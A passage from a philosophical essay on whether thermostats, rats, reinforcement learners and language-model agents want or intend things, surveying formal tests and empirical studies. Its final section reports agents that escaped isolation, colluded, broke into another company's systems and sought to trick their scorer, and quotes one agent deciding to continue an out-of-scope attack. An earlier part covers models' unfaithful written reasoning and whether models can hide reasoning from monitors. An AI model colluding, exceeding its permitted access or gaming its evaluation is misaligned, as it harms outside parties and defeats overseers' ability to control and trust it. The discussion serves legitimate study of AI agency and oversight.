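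Children seem to take longer to learn to tell an intention from a want. Kristin Feinfield and colleagues (1999) told children stories in which, for example, a boy wants to go to one place but sets off for another because his mother tells him to. He accidentally ends up where he wanted to go. Four-year-olds could generally say where he had been trying to go. Three-year-olds often couldn't, apparently because the boy had got what he wanted. He is much like Ruth, who intends to go to the dentist but would be delighted if the bus broke down outside a café.

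Young children also show Knobe's asymmetry. In 2006 Alan Leslie, Knobe and Adam Cohen told four- and five-year-olds about a boy who brings a frog to a girl's house, knowing whether it will upset her or make her happy, and not caring. The children were much more likely to say that he upset her "on purpose" than that he made her happy on purpose.

Children seem to separate intending from wanting at about the age when they start to treat careless harm as deliberate. We would expect this if Roughley is right that the concept of intention serves to tie people to what they do. But four-year-olds are also getting better at planning and at understanding false beliefs, and Henry Wellman and Louis Moses both think that a full concept of intention requires the ability to plan. Roughley answers that planning is only part of deliberation, because people also have to form the intentions they plan from.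 Researchers could test his account more directly by comparing children whose parents often ask them why they did something with children whose parents rarely do. If the first group learned to tell intentions from wants earlier, without being better at planning, Bratman's denial would be harder to maintain.

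## Whether goal-directed systems want anything

People also ascribe wants where there is nobody to hold responsible. Suppose Ruth's house is too hot, and a heating engineer tells her that the thermostat is next to a draughty door, so it thinks the house is cold and wants to warm it up. Ruth understands him and moves the thermostat. Most people would call the engineer's explanation a figure of speech, but Daniel Dennett thought it differed only in degree from saying that Ruth wants to keep her teeth.

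### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers meant it to, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can expect it to protect its queen, even though she can't follow its circuits.

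In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. This seems to make wanting too easy, because we could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the best way to do so. Dennett answered that this description doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put. The engineer's description of the thermostat helps a little, but a single rule about temperature would do as well. Describing Ruth in this way helps much more. If we know that she wants to keep her teeth and has an appointment at ten, we can predict that she will be at the surgery, whichever bus she catches.

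Other philosophers think that wanting depends on what produces the behaviour. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table that its programmers had filled in. The intentional stance would work as well on the machine as on a person, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. One can reply that nobody could build a table that big, so anything that behaves like Ruth must be better organised. On that view behaviour is good evidence of the right inner states, but anyone who gives this reply accepts that the inner states matter. Lewis would agree, because he identified a want with a state that causes what the person does.

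### Two formal definitions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that experimenters could carry out. Roughly, the test counts as agents those systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for what to do in each situation, if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

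The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left most of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to choosing left, its policy depends on where the cheese tends to be. The experimenters can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. If the cheese is usually on the right, as it was at first, a mouse that has learned about the ice should choose left in order to end up on the right.

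The experimenters tell a goal from a means by breaking the connection between them. A mouse that cared only about cheese would stop responding to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese.

The same test works as follows for Ruth's thermostat:

1. The thermostat's action is to switch the heater on or off, and its suspected goal is a room at 20 degrees.
2. Its policy is to switch the heater on below 20 degrees and off above.
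3. An engineer replaces the heater with a unit that *cools* the room when it is on.
4. At 18 degrees, the thermostat switches the unit on. The room cools to 17 degrees, and the thermostat leaves the unit on.
5. A system that adapted would now switch the unit off below 20 degrees and on above. The thermostat doesn't, so it isn't an agent.

An open window is a different kind of change. The thermostat runs the heater for longer, but only because it is applying the same rule to lower readings. This is enough to make it goal-directed by the loose definition we began with, but not by this stricter one.

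However, if the thermostat's designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would have wired it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The training process adapts to the effects of the program's actions, but the trained program generally doesn't, because its policy is fixed.

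This is a good test of whether a system is aiming at something, but a system can pass it without wanting anything in the richer senses philosophers have in mind. For example, if someone rewired the radios so their switches worked backwards, Quinn's man would presumably learn to press them the other way. The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include in their model. If they left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its goal.

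MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals when this helps us to predict. They measure how much it helps:

goal-directedness = average log-probability of the behaviour if the system has the goal − average log-probability if it acts at random

The first term comes from a model of a system that pursues the goal with whatever degree of competence makes the predictions most accurate, and is otherwise as random as possible. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives this a probability of 0.8, so the first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved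 at random would score 0.

By this measure, an ordinary thermostat that always makes the right choice between on and off gets the highest possible score for keeping the room at 20 degrees. The two definitions disagree about the thermostat because one concerns what a system does and the other concerns what it would do if its actions had different effects. A mouse that always *avoided* the cheese would also score 0.69, though a minus sign could mark the difference. Nothing can score above zero for a goal it can't affect, so the measure can't detect Ruth's want for a fine Saturday or any of the Weather Watchers' wants.

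MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may only mean that nobody has thought of the right goal. A high score can be just as misleading. If we let the goal be a system's own output, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score, because some goal fits exactly what it did. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative.

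### Whether language models use what they can do

One could instead give a language model a goal and see how hard it works towards it. Success alone is a poor guide, since a model may fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities:

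goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five simulated blocks to build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10 per cent. The experimenters separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of one block, and used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it could have built. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 centimetres, full use of its ability would give 18, and the model's towers average 17. Its score is then 2/3. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random interruptions.

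They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task 30 times with each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, produced a remark that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower.

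The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. The score doesn't just reflect ability, since GPT-4o was nearly perfect at stacking blocks as instructed but no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance but didn't bring it close to full use of its abilities. It performed worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

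A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which Everitt and colleagues point out could conflict with measuring carefully. People also trade accuracy against effort. The experiments used only one simulated environment, and the researchers couldn't systematically test models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the environment's responses. Drawing conclusions about newer models would require repeating the study with them.

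### Looking inside a model

A person may not get what she wants because she has false beliefs. If Ruth spoons gravy powder into the teapot, we need to know what she thinks the powder is before we can tell what she wants. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to answer a similar question about one model, GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it maps of mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and had it move towards a goal one square at a time.

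On the smallest mazes, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were among the best available, and on the largest, 78.7 per cent. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But it also picked up a key in 17 per cent of runs with no door, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves in those mazes were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Picking up a useless key is a little like what Quinn's man does when he turns on radios.

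They then trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistaken in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. This suggests the model was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. But two of the four possible moves can be equally good in an open space, so some mistaken moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

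The researchers could also predict the model's next move from its internal activity just before it moved. They were right 66.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. A functionalist also needs evidence that these inner states *cause* the moves. When the researchers altered the model's activity in one layer at a time, its moves didn't change. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, at particular points in the text. So the experiments found something like a map and a plan, but they didn't establish which states guide the model or isolate a state of wanting to reach the goal.

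### Whether models have stable preferences

In all these experiments, researchers gave the models their goals. In *Utility Engineering*, published in 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked whether models have preferences of their own. They described hundreds of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving some number of lives, and repeatedly made models choose between two of them. They looked for a single scale of value that would predict the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, in that they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a single scale fitted their choices better. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others.

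A forced choice can make an indifferent subject appear to have a preference. Later that year, in *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent cultural preferences varied greatly with how the experimenters presented the options. They also re-examined the comparisons between lives in different countries, and reported that GPT-4o tended to choose a neutral answer when the options included one.

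These findings don't flatly contradict each other, because choices can form a consistent pattern under one format and change under another. People's choices depend on wording too, but Ruth's want to keep her teeth explains what she says to the dentist, what she buys at the chemist and what worries her at night. If a model's preference appears only when the model has to answer A or B, it explains very little, so a functionalist has little reason to call it a want.

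### What each theory implies

The table applies the theories from earlier sections to a thermostat, a rat looking for food, a program trained by reinforcement learning to get through a maze, and a language-model agent debugging software. The functionalist verdicts assume that wanting has a long list of typical causes and effects. An account that considers only action, like Armstrong's, would attribute wants more readily.

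| System | Theory | Does it want its goal? | Reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Functional role | No | It has no beliefs about means, and nothing else holds its attention | It tries other ways to warm the room when the heater fails |
| Thermostat | Pleasure | No | Nothing suggests that it feels anything | Evidence that it feels |
| Thermostat | Seeing good | No | It registers the temperature without evaluating it | A state that presents warmth as good |
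| Thermostat | Acting for a reason | No | The reading causes it to switch, but isn't its reason | It switches because it takes something to favour doing so |
| Thermostat | Setting a standard | No | Its owner sets the standard on the dial | It can itself represent the room as being, or not being, at 20 degrees |
| Rat | Functional role | Yes | It finds new routes, notices signs of food and learns | It goes on running when it no longer has any use for the food |
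| Rat | Pleasure | Probably | It seems to enjoy food, and may be able to imagine it | Evidence that rats can't imagine absent things |
| Rat | Seeing good | Disputed | Tenenbaum says that animals take things to be good, while Gregory may credit them only with drives | Evidence about whether rats represent goodness |
| Rat | Acting for a reason | Probably | It seems to take a route because the route leads to food | Evidence that it runs only from habit |
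| Rat | Setting a standard | Unclear | It may have no conception of things being the case | Evidence about whether it has one |
| Reinforcement learner | Functional role | Partly | Reward shapes what it does, but much of the role is missing | It plans, and uses what it learns in new tasks |
| Reinforcement learner | Pleasure | No evidence | Its reward is a number | A reason to think that reward feels like something |
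| Reinforcement learner | Seeing good | Probably not | It predicts reward, which isn't the same as evaluating | A reason to count its predictions as evaluations |
| Reinforcement learner | Acting for a reason | Only if it plans | Otherwise it repeats what training strengthened | It chooses by working out the consequences |
| Reinforcement learner | Setting a standard | Probably not | Its designers chose what to reward | It represents an outcome as to be brought about |
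| Language-model agent | Functional role | Partly | It changes methods to finish a task, but its preferences may be unstable | The same preferences guide it across tasks and wordings |
| Language-model agent | Pleasure | No evidence | It learned from people how to describe pleasure | Evidence of feeling that doesn't rest on what it says |
| Language-model agent | Seeing good | Unclear | It produces evaluations, which may not be its own | Inner evaluations that cause its choices |
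| Language-model agent | Acting for a reason | Unclear | The reasons it states may not be what moves it | Changing the facts it cites reliably changes what it does |
| Language-model agent | Setting a standard | Unclear | It can produce "Let it be so" without having the attitude | An inner state that plays this part whether or not it produces the words |

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, and then, away from the lever, made the pellets sickening to them. When the rats got the lever back, they pressed it less. The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats could not have learned to press less from getting pellets they now found sickening. Adams found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing after the same treatment. The rats with less training seem to have pressed because they wanted the pellets,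 while those with more training seem to have pressed from habit.

Schroeder's theory is more likely to count reinforcement learners as wanting things, because it identifies wanting with a role in reward-based learning. If the maze program's own representation of reaching the exit drives its learning, Schroeder should say that it wants to reach the exit, even if it feels nothing. If its designers then freeze the program, it stops learning, so on his theory it no longer wants anything.

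### Why a model's "I want" is weak evidence

If someone asks a language-model agent what it wants, it may produce the sentence "I want the tests to pass". It will probably also treat "Let the tests pass, but I have no desire at all for them to pass" as absurd. This result on the Moore-paradox test doesn't show that the model wants anything, because we can use the test to identify which attitude a sentence expresses only if we assume that the speaker has attitudes to express. Language models learn from text written by people who do want things, so we should expect them to reproduce the way people talk about wanting, including what people find absurd.

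Further training also shapes what a model says about itself. Developers could train one copy of a model to say it longs to be helpful and another to say it has no desires, without making much difference to how either repairs software. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in 2023 thinking of such systems as playing roles. On their view, when a model says "I want", the words may belong to a character it is playing, as an actor's lines do.

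A model's statements about its wants would be better evidence if training on similar statements didn't explain them. Suppose researchers removed all talk of the model's own wants from its training, and it then accurately reported preferences that they had found independently in its choices. That would at least suggest that it could detect its own preferences, though whether those preferences were wants would remain an open question.

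### The dispute over artificial desires

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue in "AI Wellbeing" that some language-model agents already have beliefs and desires. They discuss the characters in a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character combines a language model with a written memory, which it uses to make plans. One character, Isabella, started with a note that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. The program then had her invite other characters and decorate the café. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents meet the leading theories' conditions for belief and desire, whether those are dispositions, inner representations or only behaviour that is best interpreted as showing beliefs and desires.

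The note does have some of the role of a want. If someone deleted it, Isabella would presumably stop inviting people, and it combines with other notes, such as those about where her friends are. A sceptic can object that it lacks most of the role, since nothing suggests that Isabella would be disappointed if nobody came, except that the model would write that she was. This is a better objection than saying that the note works like a stage direction. An actor who plays a woman planning a party has wants of her own, which we contrast with the character's, and it isn't clear that there is anyone behind Isabella whose wants we could contrast with hers.

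Patrick Butlin makes a more limited claim in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency". He argues that systems that learn by reinforcement can be agents in a minimal sense, because they interact with an environment and learn from the results to do better. He thinks we can reasonably say that such systems act for reasons if they also use a model of their environment to compare the likely consequences of different actions. If he is right, Nagel's argument would imply that these model-using systems want their ends in the weak sense. But given Pigden's objection to Nagel, we could infer little from this about what else they are disposed to do, and nothing about what they feel.

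Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that large models are cultural technologies, more like libraries or markets than agents, because they let people use information that other people have produced. The comparison fits a model that answers a question about buses better than it fits one that keeps trying repairs until the software works, because a library doesn't try another method when the first one fails.

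### If desire requires feeling

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that agents with desires may have welfare, so that things can go well or badly for them. They think this may be true even of agents that aren't conscious. According to desire-satisfaction theories of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If Isabella wants to hold a party, holding it would be good for her.

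The argument fails at its first step if hedonists are right about desire. Smithies holds that a creature that can't feel pleasure or displeasure can't want anything, however well it pursues its goals. He also warns against the popular view that desires can be defined functionally but feelings can't. If desires are dispositions to feel, defining them by their functional role requires defining feelings that way too. On his theory, the consistent choices that Mazeika found couldn't establish that a model wants anything, even if they were perfectly stable.

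But something without desires could still have welfare. According to Smithies, some simple animals feel pleasure but have no desires, and things can surely go well or badly for them. He therefore rejects theories that base welfare on desire alone, and includes pleasure as well. The important question for an artificial system would also be whether it feels anything.

Some philosophers think that consciousness is enough for moral status, even without pleasure or pain. If a being has moral status, we have to take its welfare into account. David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious but have no positive or negative feelings. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work, and concludes that Vulcans have moral status. Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to save an hour,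 though a rainforest has no welfare. He imagines Blobs, which drift about on the sea floor, seeing and thinking but indifferent to everything, including whether they continue to exist. He can't see what would make a Blob's life go better or worse for it.

Roughley's Disaffected Weather Watchers are a harder case than the Blobs. They too feel neither pleasure nor displeasure, but they set standards for the weather, so they aren't indifferent in quite the same way. If Roughley is right that setting such standards is the core of wanting, a desire-satisfaction theorist could say that rain is bad for them when their standard is sunshine. Smithies would presumably answer that we have no reason to pity them if the failure to meet a standard doesn't feel bad to anyone. A language-model agent without feelings might have such standards. Whether it could be badly off would then depend on which of these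 philosophers is right, and we couldn't settle that by measuring its behaviour better.

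## Whether goal-directed systems intend anything

Smithies thinks nothing can want without feeling, but few philosophers have said the same about intending. Bratman's planning theory defines intentions by what they do, so it seems engineers could find out whether a machine can have intentions by building one that does, which they have been trying to do since the 1980s.

### Software built from the planning theory

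In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned much of Bratman's theory into a logic for artificial agents. They started from what they called a persistent goal. An agent has the persistent goal that *p* if:

1. it has the goal that *p* come true later;
2. it believes that *p* isn't true yet; and
3. it will keep the goal at least until it believes that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

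In the simplest case, Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having the persistent goal of doing it while believing that one is about to do it. If Ruth set out for the park and wandered into the surgery by mistake, she wouldn't have done what she intended. The definition also makes her fanatical, because she would still go to have her tooth treated if it had fallen out on Wednesday. They therefore allowed a goal to depend on a reason, so that she can drop the goal when she stops believing the reason holds.

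Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff treated intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire. In 1995 they described a program that repeats a cycle. It lists its options based on what has just happened, selects some, adds them to its intentions, carries out a step, takes in new information, and drops any intentions it has fulfilled or can't fulfil. Programmers call such systems belief-desire-intention software. Engineers tested one at Sydney airport, where it helped schedule arriving aircraft.

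David Kinny and Georgeff used a similar program to test Bratman's claim that agents do better if they don't keep reconsidering their plans. Their agent scored points by reaching holes in a grid before the holes disappeared. A "bold" version finished each plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" version reconsidered after every step. The bold version did better than the cautious one when the grid changed slowly, but worse when it changed fast.

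Programmers' use of the word "intention" does not show that these programs have intentions. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against this kind of inference in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He suggested giving each part of a program a meaningless name, such as G0034, and asking whether it still seemed to do what its old name implied. The list of intentions does fairly well on this test. Whatever we call it, it controls what the program does next, rules out conflicting options and keeps the program from reopening settled questions.

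It is less clear that the requirements on intention apply to the program. If it schedules two aircraft for the same runway at the same time, something has gone wrong, but perhaps only by the standards of the people who wanted the planes to land safely. Bratman later explained the requirements by saying that conflicting plans stop a person from governing her own life, which doesn't seem to apply to an airport scheduler. Roughley's explanation is narrower still. A note in his *The Intention-Consequential Requirements and Anchoring Attributability* says that the requirements don't apply to purposes that are mere wants, such as those of someone absent-mindedly scratching her head. For him, whether they apply to the program depends on whether it asks itself what to do. Rao and Georgeff called the step that selects options "deliberate", but McDermott's advice about names applies to that one too.

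### What the agent would do if it were going to happen anyway

A trained neural network does not contain a list of intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually take intention for granted and don't combine easily with machine learning. The first objection is fairer to Rao and Georgeff than to Cohen and Levesque, who defined intention. The difficulty with machine learning is why some researchers have looked for a definition that applies to anything that chooses between actions.

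*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) begins with the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Suppose a robot can make a trip that delivers a parcel and startles a bird. The delivery is worth 5 to the robot, startling the bird is worth 0, and the trip itself is worth −1. We can test whether the robot intends either effect by asking whether it would still make the trip if that effect were certain to happen anyway.

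| What is certain anyway | Value of the trip | Value of staying at home | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 | Trip |
| The parcel arrives | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 | Home |
| The bird takes fright | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 | Trip |

Suppose a robot startles a bird while delivering a parcel. The robot intends to deliver the parcel but doesn't intend to startle the bird. It would have no reason to go if the parcel were going to arrive without it, but it would still go if the bird were going to take fright anyway. Duff uses much the same idea to test what the bomber Barrett intended, by considering whether Barrett's plan would have failed if nobody had died.

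"Certain anyway" has to mean certain whatever the agent does. McDermott told a story about a hero who resolves to rescue a girl tied to a railway line. The hero concludes that she is in no danger because he is sure he will succeed, so he doesn't rescue her.

The simple test fails if the robot has more than one good reason to go. Suppose it carries two parcels worth 5 each, and the trip is worth 9. If one parcel were certain to arrive anyway, staying at home would be worth only 5, so the robot would still go. The same is true of the other parcel, so the test implies that the robot intends to deliver neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest *set* of effects that, if all were certain, would make some alternative at least as good as going. Staying at home is worth 10 if both parcels are certain to arrive, which is more than the trip is worth. The robot intends to affect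 everything in this set, and the bird isn't in it because adding the bird makes no difference.

Another problem arises when a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer and the patient dies. The doctor would not have operated if it had made no difference to whether the patient lived, but he certainly didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say he intended to affect *whether* the patient lived, and that an agent intends a particular result only if it is the best of those the agent thought possible.

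Ward and colleagues found a fault in this last step. They describe a program that recommends videos and scores points when the user watches. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its best possible score, although its recommendations can't cause this. On the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only when he is asleep. Ward and colleagues instead ask which results, if guaranteed in particular circumstances whatever the agent chose, would make another choice just as good. They prove that on their definition an agent intends only what it believes it can affect, which fits the fact that Ruth can't intend Saturday to be fine.

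The definition also rightly depends on what the agent believes. In an example philosophers often discuss, a man on his way to kill his uncle is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

What an agent intends also depends on which alternatives we compare its action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone choosing between two jobs that both pay $1,000. He takes the one that will impress his girlfriend rather than the one that would please his parents. If we compare this with taking no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. A person can usually tell us which alternatives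 he was considering. With a robot, we may have to choose the alternatives ourselves, so two observers who agreed on every fact about it could disagree about what it intends.

Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, not an intention for the future. The player of Bratman's linked video games would satisfy their definition for whichever target he hits, though Bratman thinks he intends to hit neither. The definition identifies what an agent is aiming at, but an agent can aim at something without being settled on it.

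### Applying the test to trained systems

We rarely know what a trained system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. In this version, we make an outcome certain and see whether the system changes its policy. The two versions give the same answer if the system always does the best thing available, whatever we change, and switches policies only when it gains by switching.

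In a video game called CoinRun, researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the far right. Guaranteeing it the coin didn't change what it did, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its running there. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

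Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him medical attention. In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple.

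These are single conversations with an old model, but they also have a more basic problem. If a second heater keeps the room at 20 degrees, a thermostat leaves its own heater off without changing its policy. GPT-4 may likewise have been applying a fixed rule to a new prompt. Ward and colleagues admit that it is unclear what counts as a policy in a language model, and their demonstrations assume that a reply with a different meaning shows a different policy. On that assumption, the thermostat seems to pass their test too.

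Another of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, naming the explosive made the model treat the request differently. Making an outcome certain usually requires mentioning it, and the mention itself may change a language model's response.

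### Planned rhymes

Looking inside the model avoids this problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" before the model began the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

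This is better evidence of planning than the maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, in which altering the model's activity in a single layer didn't change its moves. The word at the end seems to help determine the words before it, as Ruth's appointment at ten determines which bus she catches. But "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, which suggests that the model had not yet settled between them. The plan also lasts for only one line of verse, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model resists reconsidering it or makes other plans fit around it.

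Agents built on language models often write down their longer plans. Before repairing a program, such an agent may list its steps and check the list after each one. The list does much of what Rao and Georgeff's list of intentions did. A functionalist should probably say that such an agent has intentions, at least while the task lasts, if it sticks to its list, works out how to carry out each item, and revises the list when two items conflict.

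### Whether written reasoning is deliberation

Many models also produce pages of reasoning before they act, and these often read like a person making a decision, with questions such as "Should I try the other file first?" followed by an answer. Roughley's minimal deliberation requires little more than asking oneself what to do and thereby ending one's uncertainty. It is hard to know whether the model's uncertainty ends this way, or whether the text only resembles what people write while deciding.

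Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar with arithmetic. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, a model described the standard method of carrying the one, but it had used one process to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit.

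People also give inaccurate accounts of their reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among identical stockings tended to pick the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality. We still say that the shoppers made a choice, and a person can likewise deliberate and then explain their reasons inaccurately.

The written reasoning also seems to matter more when the task is hard. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a model couldn't do a task without writing out its reasoning, it had difficulty hiding what it was doing from a reader. Similarly, a long calculation on paper may not record everything a person thought, but if she couldn't have got the answer without it, it is part of how she got there.

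Researchers could test for deliberation more directly by replacing "I'll try the other file first" with the opposite decision and seeing whether the model acts on the replacement. If it does, the sentence controls what the model does, as a decision should. But the model would then be in much the same position as Beth, whom the hypnotist gave a false memory of deciding to go to the dentist. Roughley would deny that the model intended to do what the forged sentence said. A functionalist would care only about how well the forged decision held up against later temptations.

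Roughley also allows intentions without deliberation, provided that the want has been conscious and has no rival. According to the global workspace theory of consciousness, a state is conscious if it is available to many processes at once, such as memory, reasoning and speech. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published work on workspace-like representations in language models. If a model holds a goal in a representation of that kind, it might meet Roughley's consciousness condition as a workspace theorist understands it. Evidence about availability will not persuade those who think that consciousness involves feeling. The model would also have to be able to deliberate, since Roughley holds that every creature that intends can do so.

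### Inferring a motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' motives with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about the program that would score their work, hoping to trick it, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

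The evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR had AI systems classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The systems classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. About 60 of the agents were classified as mainly seeking information about the scorer.

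METR acknowledges that these figures are uncertain. Its staff didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the classifications, was one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

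The agents' sacrifices are better evidence than what they wrote. Some ended their own attempts early, or risked ruining them, to learn about the scorer and pass on what they found. An agent that wanted only the answer to its own task would have had no reason to do this. Ward's test suggests giving some agents the scorer's code at the start to see whether they still break in, which would help settle the question. METR couldn't have run this experiment with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident.

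Some of what the agents did looks like planning in Bratman's sense. They divided up the work, asked one another to hold off, and sometimes waited for objections. One considered writing to an outsider for access, asked the others for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. Some of their reasoning has the form of a decision. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If a person had written that, we would not doubt that she had considered whether to go on and decided to.

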